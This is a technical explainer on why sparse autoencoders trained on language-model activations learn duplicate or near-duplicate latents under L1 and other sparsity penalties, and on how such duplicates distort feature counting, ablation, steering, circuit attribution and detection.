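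The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the L1 penalty. With a squared penalty of coefficient 0.1, the best activations in the same example are about 2.88 and 0.88. For two identical latents, they are 1.88 each. Statisticians call this tendency to give similar predictors similar coefficients the grouping effect. It comes from the squared penalty, not from L1 as critics claim.

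The squared term could still help, because when latents are very similar, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the L1 code. At a cosine of 0.99, moving the input from strength 4 along one latent to strength 4 along the other changes it by only 0.57, but the code moves from (3.95, 0) to (0, 3.95), a change of 5.6. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that a one-step encoder can't reproduce such jumps, so training pushes the unstable latents below their firing threshold and they die. If that is right, imperfect encoders should end up with fewer near-duplicate latents under L1. A squared penalty makes the code change more smoothly, which should keep more latents alive, including similar ones.

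Their experiments don't isolate this effect. On Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, plain L1 lost about 25% of the signal's magnitude when around 22 latents were active. The elastic net gave more than 200 active latents, whose directions had a median condition number above 10¹³. The condition number is 1 when the active directions are perpendicular and grows without limit as one of them approaches a combination of the others. For two directions with cosine c, it is (1 + c)/(1 − c), or 199 at a cosine of 0.99.

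Chaudhry and colleagues compute the value of 10¹³ over all the latents active anywhere in a batch of inputs. If a batch activates more than 512 latents, their directions can't be linearly independent in a 512-dimensional space, and the value will be enormous even if no two latents are alike. A value of 10¹³ therefore doesn't prove extreme duplication. The paper also gives no figures for the similarity of decoder directions under plain L1, so we can't compare the elastic net with it on that measure.

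Chaudhry and colleagues propose the adaptive elastic net, which combines the squared penalty with an L1 penalty that has a different weight for each latent. The weight falls as the latent's average activation rises. In the version they used for Llama 3.1 8B, a latent with three times the average activation of its duplicate has about 0.58 times the L1 weight. Moving activation from the weaker copy to the stronger one lowers the L1 penalty, so the weights discourage duplicates, while the squared penalty encourages them. When discussing their results, they say that frequently active latents have larger weights. That would spread activation more evenly, but it contradicts their formula.

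With two terms pulling in opposite directions, mixed results are no surprise. For each latent, Chaudhry and colleagues took the highest absolute cosine with any other latent, and they report the 90th percentile and the maximum across the dictionary:

| SAE | Active latents | 90th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 32 | 0.329 | 0.989 |
| Pythia-70M, adaptive elastic net | 34 | 0.628 | 0.963 |
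| Llama 3.1 8B, TopK | 128 | 0.438 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive elastic net | 126 | 0.218 | 0.989 |

The adaptive elastic net roughly doubled the 90th percentile on Pythia-70M and halved it on Llama. The TopK rows are more informative about L1 because those SAEs had no L1 penalty. Each still contains at least one pair of nearly parallel or nearly opposite directions, with an absolute cosine of 0.989 on Pythia-70M and 1.000 on Llama. However, both SAEs also lacked the auxiliary loss that usually revives dead latents, and about 80% of the latents in the Llama SAE were dead, so they may not represent TopK as most researchers use it.

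### The claim that L1 learns too many features

The suspicion of L1 also comes from experiments on toy data. In 2024, interpretability researchers reported that L1 SAEs learned more features than had generated the data, and proposed an Lp penalty with p below one instead. They announced a full write-up, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Without it, we can't tell whether the extra latents were co-active duplicates, alternating duplicates, combinations of features or noise. Only co-active duplicates would contradict the calculations above, and even those could be caused by weight decay or the starting weights.

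An earlier set of toy experiments, from 2022, used a score that could not detect duplicates. The data came from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. L1 SAEs with between one and eight times as many latents as true features recovered almost all of the directions. But the score used only the latent closest to each true feature, so an SAE with five copies of every latent would have scored as well as one with a single copy.

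Whether the spare latents died depended on the strength of the penalty. Almost no latents were dead when the SAE had no more latents than there were true features, but dead latents appeared as the dictionary and the penalty coefficient grew. The experiments also averaged the penalty over the latents instead of summing it, so at the same coefficient, an SAE with eight times as many latents had one eighth of the penalty on each unit of activation. A surplus of live latents in a large dictionary could therefore result from a penalty that was too weak, whatever its shape.

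*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a measure that would detect the surplus. It generates data from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and matches each latent to the true feature with the closest direction. Uniqueness is the number of different features matched, divided by the number of latents. Two copies of a French latent would match the same feature and lower the score. A second measure, such as the co-firing rate, would be needed to distinguish duplicates that fire together from those that alternate.

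Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison of L1 with four other designs reports different scores, but one of these is indirectly relevant. It pairs every latent with a different true feature and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. If an SAE has two French latents, only one can be paired with French, and the other is paired with a feature it fits badly, which lowers the average. L1 SAEs had the best score of all five designs when the strength of each feature varied widely from input to input. That would be surprising if L1 filled dictionaries with duplicates. But these SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, so they had far less room for duplicates than the oversized dictionaries of the 2022 experiments.

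## When specialised near-duplicates lower the penalty

Similar latents lower the L1 penalty when each one represents a different combination of features. As with massive activations, one latent that writes the sum of two perpendicular signals adds less to the penalty than two latents that write them separately. If French text and legal text each add a signal of strength 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2 on a French legal passage, while a combined latent has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both the French and the legal direction, so it partly repeats each of them.

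To save on joint passages without losing the separate features, the SAE needs three latents, of which only one fires at a time. If the first coordinate is French and the second is legal, these encoder scores work:

| Latent | Score | French (1, 0) | Legal (0, 1) | Both (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French only | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Legal only | x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| French and legal | 1.41(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

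The ReLU removes the negative scores, and the reconstruction is exact on all three inputs. But this works only if the strengths are fixed. If French occurs alone at strength 2, the combination latent also fires, and the SAE returns (3, 1) instead of (2, 0).

Other sparsity rules can also favour one combined latent over two separate ones. Combining them lowers L0 from 2 to 1, whatever the signals' strengths. The L1 saving depends on those strengths. If the legal signal had a strength of only 0.1, the penalty would fall from 1.1 to 1.005. TopK strongly favours the combined latent, but only when k is too small to leave room for both separate latents.

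### Would an SAE give up a rare feature for a combination?

In early 2024, a critic of SAEs argued that this reduction in the penalty could make them miss true features. Suppose an SAE has three latents, and the data contain French, legal text and a rarer feature of strength 1, such as chess notation, that occurs by itself. If the SAE uses its third latent for "French and legal", no latent represents chess notation.

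Whether this lowers the total loss depends on λ and on how common each kind of passage is. Ignoring shrinkage, the combination latent lowers the loss by 0.59λ on each French legal passage, while leaving out chess raises it from λ to 1 on each chess passage. At λ = 0.1, the combination lowers the total loss only if French legal passages are more than about 15 times as common as chess passages. At λ = 0.5, they need to be only about 1.7 times as common. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, separate latents would miss half of every French legal passage, so the combination lowers the total loss as soon as those passages outnumber chess passages. With k = 2, it gains nothing. The danger therefore comes from strong sparsity pressure of any kind, not from L1 alone.

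The critic rejected two simple fixes, lowering λ and enlarging the SAE. A smaller λ weakens the incentive to learn specialised near-duplicates but also lets the SAE use less sparse codes, and there may be no value that avoids both problems. A larger SAE has enough latents to represent chess, but it can also use the extra latents for French and legal text in other proportions.

Feature splitting may have the same explanation. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for "the" in mathematical prose in a small SAE. In a larger SAE, they found one for "the" in topology and algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. They suggested that larger SAEs were getting closer to the model's own, finer features. On the critic's account, the model may instead have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and the SAE learns latents for their common combinations. Both accounts predict clusters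 of similar latents that grow denser in larger SAEs, so finding such clusters can't show which is correct.

### Is a combination less true than its parts?

A toy experiment soon followed, using data with four features that we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. A small network stored the features in a plane, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The experimenters then trained L1 SAEs on points in this plane.

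When colour and shape always had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned pairs such as "red circle". Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found any of the original features. Changing λ and the learning rate didn't reliably help. When the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly.

Several readers replied that this was not a failure. When the strengths are equal, every input lies on one of the plane's two diagonals, and no input shows a colour without a shape. The SAE is trained only on these points, and nothing in them identifies the colour and shape axes as the true ones. The reply seems right for this dataset, and one of the experimenters accepted it.

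The argument is less convincing when the strengths are independent, because the points then fill a square. An evenly filled square has the same variance in every direction, although one reader said that it varies most along its diagonals. The preference for the diagonals comes from L1. If each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 with latents along the colour and shape axes and 0.94 with latents along the diagonals. L0 doesn't distinguish them, since almost every input needs two latents either way. Of the results in this debate, this one depends most clearly on L1.

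The original features can be identified from the data once they also occur alone. In another test, 75% of inputs had just one feature. An SAE with four latents would then have an average penalty of 0.63 along the original axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The SAEs found the original features more often than before, but still not reliably. Training probably got stuck, since many SAEs in the equal-strength test also missed the diagonals that would have minimised their loss.

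Another reply, that the SAE loses nothing because four pairs can still describe everything in the plane, doesn't answer the worry about chess. All four features in these experiments were equally common, and none was rare enough to drop.

An L1 SAE doesn't necessarily learn combinations of features just because the features are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an L1 SAE with two latents on two perpendicular features. One feature occurred on 20% of the inputs that had the other feature and on 10% of those that didn't. The SAE recovered both features exactly, but it had no third latent for their combination, so the test doesn't show what a larger SAE would do.

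### From one parent to several similar latents

The incentive is stronger when a specific feature (the child) never occurs without a more general one (the parent). Suppose the parent, French, has strength 3, and its children, French legal text, French recipes and French football reports, each add a signal of strength 1 along their own direction.

A small SAE might have only a French latent, which fires at 3 and misses the topics. A larger SAE can add a latent for each topic. If these latents carry only the topic signals, a French legal passage needs activations of 3 and 1, for a penalty of 4. Turning the legal latent's direction towards French can lower the penalty. Once the latent points along the sum of the French and legal signals, it reconstructs the passage alone with an activation of 3.16. In this arrangement, known as feature absorption, the French latent must not fire on legal passages,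 so its encoder turns away from the legal direction.

The same happens with recipes and football. Each topic latent now has a cosine of 0.95 with the French direction and 0.9 with the other topic latents. If the topics cover all French text, the French latent never fires and the split is complete. If they cover only part of it, the French latent still fires on French text outside those topics.

At French strength 10, the topic latents would have a cosine of 0.99 with one another, but each would still need 0.95 units less activation than the 11 units needed for separate coding. Latents that are almost identical can therefore lower the L1 penalty. The saving can never exceed the strength of the topic signal, and is zero without that signal. Exact duplicates that alternate save nothing, because each would have the same activation as the single latent it replaced.

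Chanin and colleagues prove that L1 favours absorption in the simplest case. A parent P and a child C have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and C occurs only with P. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The parent latent has encoder P − δC and decoder P.
- The child latent has encoder C and decoder C + δP.

When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires at 1. When the parent and child features are both present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the activations in the second case add up to 2 − δ, so more absorption (a larger δ) always lowers the penalty.

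The proof overstates the drop in L1 because it doesn't hold the child's decoder to length 1. With a decoder of unit length, the child latent must fire at √(1 + δ²), and the L1 total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). The conclusion still holds, because this total falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers L1, while L0 stays at 2 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 1.

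Their toy experiment agrees well with this corrected formula. The data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the other features on 5% each. When all four were independent, an L1 SAE with four latents learned them exactly. When one feature occurred only with the parent, the SAE absorbed the parent into that child's latent. With some variation in the parent's strength, absorption was only partial:

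| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

Setting δ to 0.78 reproduces these numbers almost exactly. The child latent always contributes 0.78 along the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds any remainder. When the parent feature has a strength of 0.75, which is less than 0.78, the parent latent does not activate even though its feature is present.

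Absorption also weakens when the child sometimes occurs alone. In one test, where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on joint inputs. In a similar test, the parent latent fired at 0.61 with an L1 coefficient of 0.005 and stopped firing when the coefficient rose to 0.02. This worsened reconstruction on inputs with only the child, where the SAE's combined latent could return at most half of each feature.

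A parent with three children behaves as the French example predicts. In *Feature Hedging*, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and each child on 15% of those. Although the SAE started from the correct solution, training turned the parent latent's encoder away from all three children.

### Absorption without L1

Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term, and it absorbed the parent feature too. An average of 2.14 of the data's 12 features were active, but the SAE could use only 2 latents per input (k = 2). Coding each active feature separately would have slightly exceeded this limit, while full absorption needed only 1.9 latents, so absorption improved the reconstruction. The experiment doesn't show whether a k of 3 would have removed the incentive to absorb.

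The best-known example in a language model also comes from an SAE without L1, a Gemma Scope SAE that uses JumpReLU. One of its latents fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", and a second latent fires on "short". Chanin and colleagues found the direction for "starts with S" by training a linear probe, a classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. The "short" latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the signal. Removing the latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the latent that didn't lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

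Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones. It also appeared in L1 SAEs for two other language models and in TopK SAEs for one of those models. Absorption therefore follows from pressure for sparsity in general.

Absorption also does not always produce near-duplicates. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.12 with "starts with S" and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is about 0.01. Absorbing latents are similar only when the parent feature makes up most of each one, as French does in the example above.

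### When the SAE is too small or too sparse

Features can also mix for reasons largely unrelated to the penalty. If an SAE has too few latents, one latent may carry parts of several correlated features because this lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. In their simplest test, an SAE had a single latent for a parent feature and its child, which occurred on 20% of the parent's inputs. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent.

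Minimising reconstruction error alone should produce this mixture. If a latent's activation is the dot product of its direction with the input, the direction with the smallest average squared error has a child component 0.24 times as large as its parent component. Raising the L1 coefficient didn't help, because the child occurs only with the parent and so never makes the latent fire more often.

When the two features were merely correlated, a stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing. The latent mixed them at a coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1, because a mixed latent would also fire when only the second feature was present. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and the L1 penalty made no difference.

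To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The old latents changed most in narrow SAEs, and some change remained even at 65,536 latents. Making an SAE wider therefore reduces hedging, but it also tends to increase absorption. BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs.

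An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave a BatchTopK SAE five latents for five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. The SAE learned all five features when L0 was set to 2, but at 1.8 it moved away from the correct solution even when training started there. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the feature they were correlated with.

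When the correlations were negative, the four latents took on a negative amount of the shared feature instead. This also makes them more alike, because two equal negative components raise the cosine similarity as much as two positive ones. The similarity can still be modest, such as 0.2 when the shared part is half as large as each latent's own part.

In a larger test, the SAE had a strong incentive to mix features. The data had 50 features, with 11 active on average, but the SAE could use only 5 latents per input. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features under the same limit. JumpReLU SAEs also had the least similar decoder directions when their L0 matched the true value. None of these SAEs used L1, but a large λ also lowers L0, so L1 SAEs may mix features for the same reason.

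### Signals that vary continuously

Some signals have no fixed set of child features. For instance, a language model may represent the days of the week around a circle, so that the direction changes gradually with the day. An SAE can represent this circle with latents that each cover a short arc, which is called tiling.

Suppose the signal always has strength 1, and neighbouring latents are separated by an angle Δ. The two nearest latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly. For a point at angle θ from the middle of the gap, their activations add up to cos θ / cos(Δ/2). The average over the gap is

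tan(Δ/2) / (Δ/2) ≈ 1 + Δ²/12

with Δ in radians. The penalty can't fall below 1, so Δ²/12 is roughly all that finer tiling can still save:

| Latents | Angle Δ | Neighbours' cosine | Mean L1, two latents | Mean squared error, one latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.2732 | 0.1817 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.0548 | 0.0498 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.0058 | 0.0057 |
| 48 | 7.5° | 0.99 | 1.0014 | 0.0014 |

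The last column applies when only one latent may fire and its activation is optimal. The error shrinks at the same rate, so a strict limit on L0 also favours tiling. If two latents may fire, four directions are enough to reconstruct the whole circle, and adding more does not help TopK.

L1 therefore favours close neighbours, but very weakly. At λ = 0.1, going from 24 to 48 latents lowers the average penalty by about 0.0004, or 0.00002 per added latent. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 would reduce the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurred. On the penalty alone, adding another latent for the circle is better only if the separate feature is about 50,000 times rarer than the circle.

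The same calculation gives less reason to worry about endless combination latents, because later ones lower the penalty by less. If French and legal signals mix in every proportion, the directions between them form a quarter circle. The first combination latent, halfway between the two, lowers the average penalty by 17%. Adding two more, one on either side of it, lowers the penalty by only another 4%.

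Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. This makes sense because halving the spacing between latents takes about twice as many along a line, four times as many across a surface, and even more in higher dimensions.

They also worked out when tiling would crowd out rare features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, common continuous features take a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

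It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this situation. The measured β for spheres in six to eight dimensions was about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents. But those rates fall with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative under their formula. Their more speculative range, 0.07 to 0.34, is based on how language models improve with size.

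A stronger reason for doubt is that real signals also vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength range from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably due to the one-step encoder. A latent needs a negative offset to fire only within 15° of its direction at strength 1. With that offset, it fires within 61° at strength 2 and not at all at strength 0.9. In the 2024 debate, the critic made a similar point in reply to a reader who said that an unlimited SAE could give every input its own latent.

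JumpReLU SAEs with the tanh penalty, which levels off for strong activations, behaved much the same way on both kinds of data, so tiling doesn't depend on L1 in practice either.

Real models still show something like tiling. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B, using L1 SAEs and four other designs. The SAEs spread each concept over many partly redundant latents that covered overlapping ranges, although in principle a few latents could span the concept's space and fire together on every example. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

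These latents need not point in similar directions. For colours, days and temperature, the paper compares three latents per concept and finds that decoder cosine fails to group them by concept. Measures based on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, do much better. Nine latents are a small sample, but the results suggest that the near-duplicates around a toy circle are a poor guide to how SAEs divide a continuous concept in a language model.

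## What duplicate features do to interpretation

Duplicate features do little harm to an SAE's reconstructions, whatever produces them. They cause problems when someone treats each latent as one concept, and which problems they cause depends on the task and on whether the duplicates fire together.

### Counting concepts

Duplicate features inflate estimates of how many concepts a model has when those estimates are based on the number of live latents. If French has two latents, the estimate is one too high, whether they are co-active or alternating. Correcting it requires a count of duplicates, but most of the available measurements are of something slightly different.

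*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters the decoder directions of published SAEs, then divides the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median was 2.18 latents per dimension for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Similar latents are therefore concentrated in few dimensions, but they need not be duplicates. For example, seven latents for the days of the week, evenly spaced around a circle, would each have a different meaning but occupy only two dimensions, giving a ratio of 3.5.

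Another approach, called stitching, moves latents from one SAE into another. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, used L1 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They added each latent of the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time:

| Highest decoder cosine with the smaller SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
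| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a latent that closely matches one in the smaller SAE tends to raise the error because the combined SAE then writes the same signal twice. If the smaller SAE reconstructs a French signal of 4 as 3.9 and the added latent also writes 3.9, the total is 7.8 and the squared error rises from 0.01 to 14.4.

More than half of the larger SAE's latents resemble a latent in the smaller one, but they aren't necessarily duplicates of each other. Two latents in the larger SAE can each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the same latent in the smaller SAE and still be perpendicular to each other.

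Bussmann and Leask also swapped groups of matching latents, and L0 usually fell. Replacing one French latent with two alternating copies would leave L0 unchanged, and replacing it with two copies that fire together would raise L0. The drop is more consistent with combination latents than with copies, since one combination latent can replace several simpler ones, although latents that fire less often would also lower L0.

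They then built a stitched SAE from latents with no close match among those already included. After they retrained its decoder, it had a lower error with 40,214 latents than an ordinary SAE had with 98,304. Stitched SAEs also use more latents per input, which lowers the error by itself, so this result doesn't show that the other 58,000 were redundant. One stitched SAE with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

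The follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tests whether any SAE size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. Its stitching results suggest that smaller SAEs miss some features, while larger ones contain features that are combinations of simpler ones. Counting features might therefore give the wrong number of concepts even in a dictionary without duplicates. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchical concepts, so a split doesn't show that the language model lacks the broader concept.

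### Removing one latent

A removal test can badly understate the importance of a co-active duplicate. Suppose the log-odds that a model's next word is French are 4s − 4, where s is the French signal that reaches the later layers. Two latents supply a signal of 2 each:

| Latents removed | Signal left | Log-odds | Probability of French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 12 | 99.999% |
| Either one | 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
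| Both | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |

Removing either latent lowers the probability by 1.8 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 98. Testing the latents separately and adding the effects would therefore give less than 4 points. Measuring log-odds helps, because the two effects of 8 add to the full 16, but each latent still looks half as important as the signal it carries. With four equal copies, removing one lowers the probability by only 0.03 percentage points.

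When two duplicate latents alternate, each firing on half of the French passages, removing one has the full effect on its half and none on the rest. Averaged over all French text, the measured effect is half the true effect. Measuring only the passages where the latent fires gives the correct effect, but the latent then seems to matter for a narrower kind of text.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind an AI assistant's personas, uses steering instead of removal partly because other latents might carry the same representation and hide the effect of removing one. This was a precaution, not based on a count of duplicates in the SAEs studied.

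### Steering with one latent

Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to change its behaviour. If the researcher chooses the strength directly, duplicates hardly matter, because adding 4 units along the French direction has the same effect whichever copy supplied the direction. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives have nearly the same effect at equal strength, raising the target word's score by an average of 0.56 and 0.61.

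Duplicates cause problems when the strength of an intervention depends on the latent's own activation. Doubling one of two co-active French latents raises the total signal from 4 to 6 instead of 8, and setting it to zero leaves 2. If the duplicates alternate, doubling or silencing one affects only half of the passages. Holding one at 4 gives a signal of 4 where it would have fired anyway and 8 where the other copy fires.

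### Dividing credit in a circuit

A circuit analysis estimates how much each latent contributes to an output, and it usually drops small contributions to keep the result readable. Suppose a French feature contributes 0.12 and the cut-off is 0.1. The analysis would keep a single French latent, but it would drop two copies that are active together, because each would contribute only 0.06. If two successive layers each have two copies, the credit is split among four paths of 0.03 each. The total is still correct, so summing the copies' contributions before applying the cut-off would solve the problem.

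When duplicate latents alternate, only one gets credit on any single input, so the explanation changes from input to input. Zhang and Wang give the example of a colour concept split among latents that each respond to colour in a different context. Whenever colour affects the output, the whole effect is attributed to one of these latents, so the explanation includes that latent's context as well as colour. Each latent also looks less important than the concept when averaged over many inputs.

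In the median SAE, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. Redundancy is also more common among dominant latents, so the errors it causes could affect a noticeable share of an explanation. How often duplicate features mislead a circuit analysis was not measured.

### Detecting a concept with one latent

Co-active duplicates are almost harmless for detection. Either French latent fires on every French passage, so monitoring one is enough. The only risk is applying a threshold based on the full signal to a single latent. If the threshold is 3 and the latent fires at 2, every French passage will be missed.

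An alternating duplicate finds only half of the French passages, however low the threshold. It can still look like an excellent detector if the researcher checks only the passages where it fires, since all of them are French. Feature splitting causes the same problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

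### A causal audit of matched latents

To find a detector for a known concept, researchers often take the latent whose decoder direction is closest to the concept's direction. Bal (2026) tested whether such latents fire when the concept is present in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a small network that compressed 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on this network, matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90.

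In an SAE with k = 13, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. Bal's abstract gives this as up to 77% of recovered features, but only one of the 17 had reached 0.90. In a fairer, more tightly controlled rerun, the matched latent never fired for 3 of 18 recovered features at k = 13 and for 2 of 22 at k = 4.

All five failures in the rerun have the same cause. The network had stored two features at opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had one latent for that direction. The latent matched both features almost perfectly by absolute cosine, but a ReLU latent can fire for only one end. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have ruled out the match to the other feature. The latents were still useful for steering. When Bal applied one of them with a negative sign, the feature it never fired for moved 310 times as much as the other features did on average.

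Bal didn't measure duplicates, but some of the original 17 cases might involve them. Bal tested only the latent closest to each feature, and another of the 128 latents could have fired for the feature when the closest one didn't.

Bal found something like the reverse of duplication in a published GPT-2 SAE, where one latent was the closest match for 8 of 83 unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Only seven concepts reached even a lower threshold of 0.5, and for one of those the latent never fired. Each concept's direction came from 16 prompts, so poor estimates may explain some of the shared matches.

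### Matching latents across training runs

If SAEs found a model's true features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

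By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Many of the unshared latents had good explanations, so they weren't simply noise. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with L1 overlapped more than TopK SAEs, in line with Delisle and Tan's results.

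Duplicates could lower these figures even when the SAEs represent the same things. If one run learns a single French latent and the other learns two, one copy has no partner. Paulo and Belrose didn't count duplicates, but they repeated the comparison using each latent's nearest neighbour, which lets two copies match the same latent. The shared fraction hardly changed, so surplus copies with similar encoders can't explain much of the disagreement. Alternating duplicates still might, because their encoders can differ enough to fail the 0.7 test under either matching method.

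Suvorikova and colleagues divide each latent among several counterparts instead of requiring one-to-one pairs. They weight latents by energy, the average squared activation. If one SAE has a single French latent and another has two equal alternating copies, half of the first latent's energy goes to each copy. The activation cosine between the original and a copy is the square root of that copy's share. This gives 0.71 for two equal copies and 0.5 for four, so a fixed cut-off of 0.7 would miss the match if there were four copies instead of two.

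In one comparison on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, 98.75% of the energy of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar latent in another run, but made up only 54.76% of that second latent's total energy. This result also compares SAEs rather than counting duplicates.

### The cost in description length

Duplicates also make an explanation longer without making it more accurate. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone else. With D latents in the dictionary, describing one input takes at most about

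L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

Each active latent needs B bits for its activation and log₂ D bits to identify it among the D latents. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and B = 7 needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the model's 768 raw activations.

Now suppose every latent gets a duplicate:

| Dictionary | D | L0 | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duplicates | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
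| Alternating duplicates | 50,000 | 65 | 1,470 |
| Co-active duplicates | 50,000 | 130 | 2,939 |

Alternating duplicates add one bit per active latent, to specify which copy fired, while co-active duplicates more than double the total. The formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once. But the dictionary's size may be the larger burden for people, since either kind of duplicate gives them 25,000 more latents to inspect and label.

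Splitting latents can shorten the description of which ones fire if the features they represent often occur together. For latents that are either on or off, describing one that fires with probability p takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per input. If French and legal text each make up 2% of the inputs, two separate latents take 0.283 bits. Three latents, for French only, legal only and both, take 0.242 bits if half of the French text is legal, but slightly more than 0.283 bits if the two topics are independent. L0 falls in both cases, so minimising L0 always favours the split, while minimising description length favours it only when the combination is common enough.

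Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this criterion on SAEs for images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents resembling whole digits. They didn't count duplicates, so the extra description length attributed to duplication here comes from the formula, not from an experiment.

### Can researchers group split latents afterwards?

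Some researchers reasonably prefer too much splitting to latents that mix concepts, because they can group split latents later. If one latent fires at 2 for French and also at 2 for chess, its activation doesn't show which was present. But if ten latents share the French signal, adding their activations recovers it. Grouping exact duplicates this way loses nothing and fixes the errors in counting, removal, credit and detection.

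Co-active duplicates are easy to group because their directions and activations both match. Alternating duplicates are harder to group because they never fire together, so they can be matched only by their decoder directions and their effects on the model. *C²R (2026)*, a training method meant to reduce splitting, treats similar decoder directions as a sign that latents are fragments of one feature. But Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the cosine similarity of latents' decoder directions and the similarity of their written explanations.

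Linking similar pairs into larger groups can also put dissimilar latents in the same group. The Mistral-7B clusters described earlier join any two latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, so two latents joined only through a third can be 120° apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.5.

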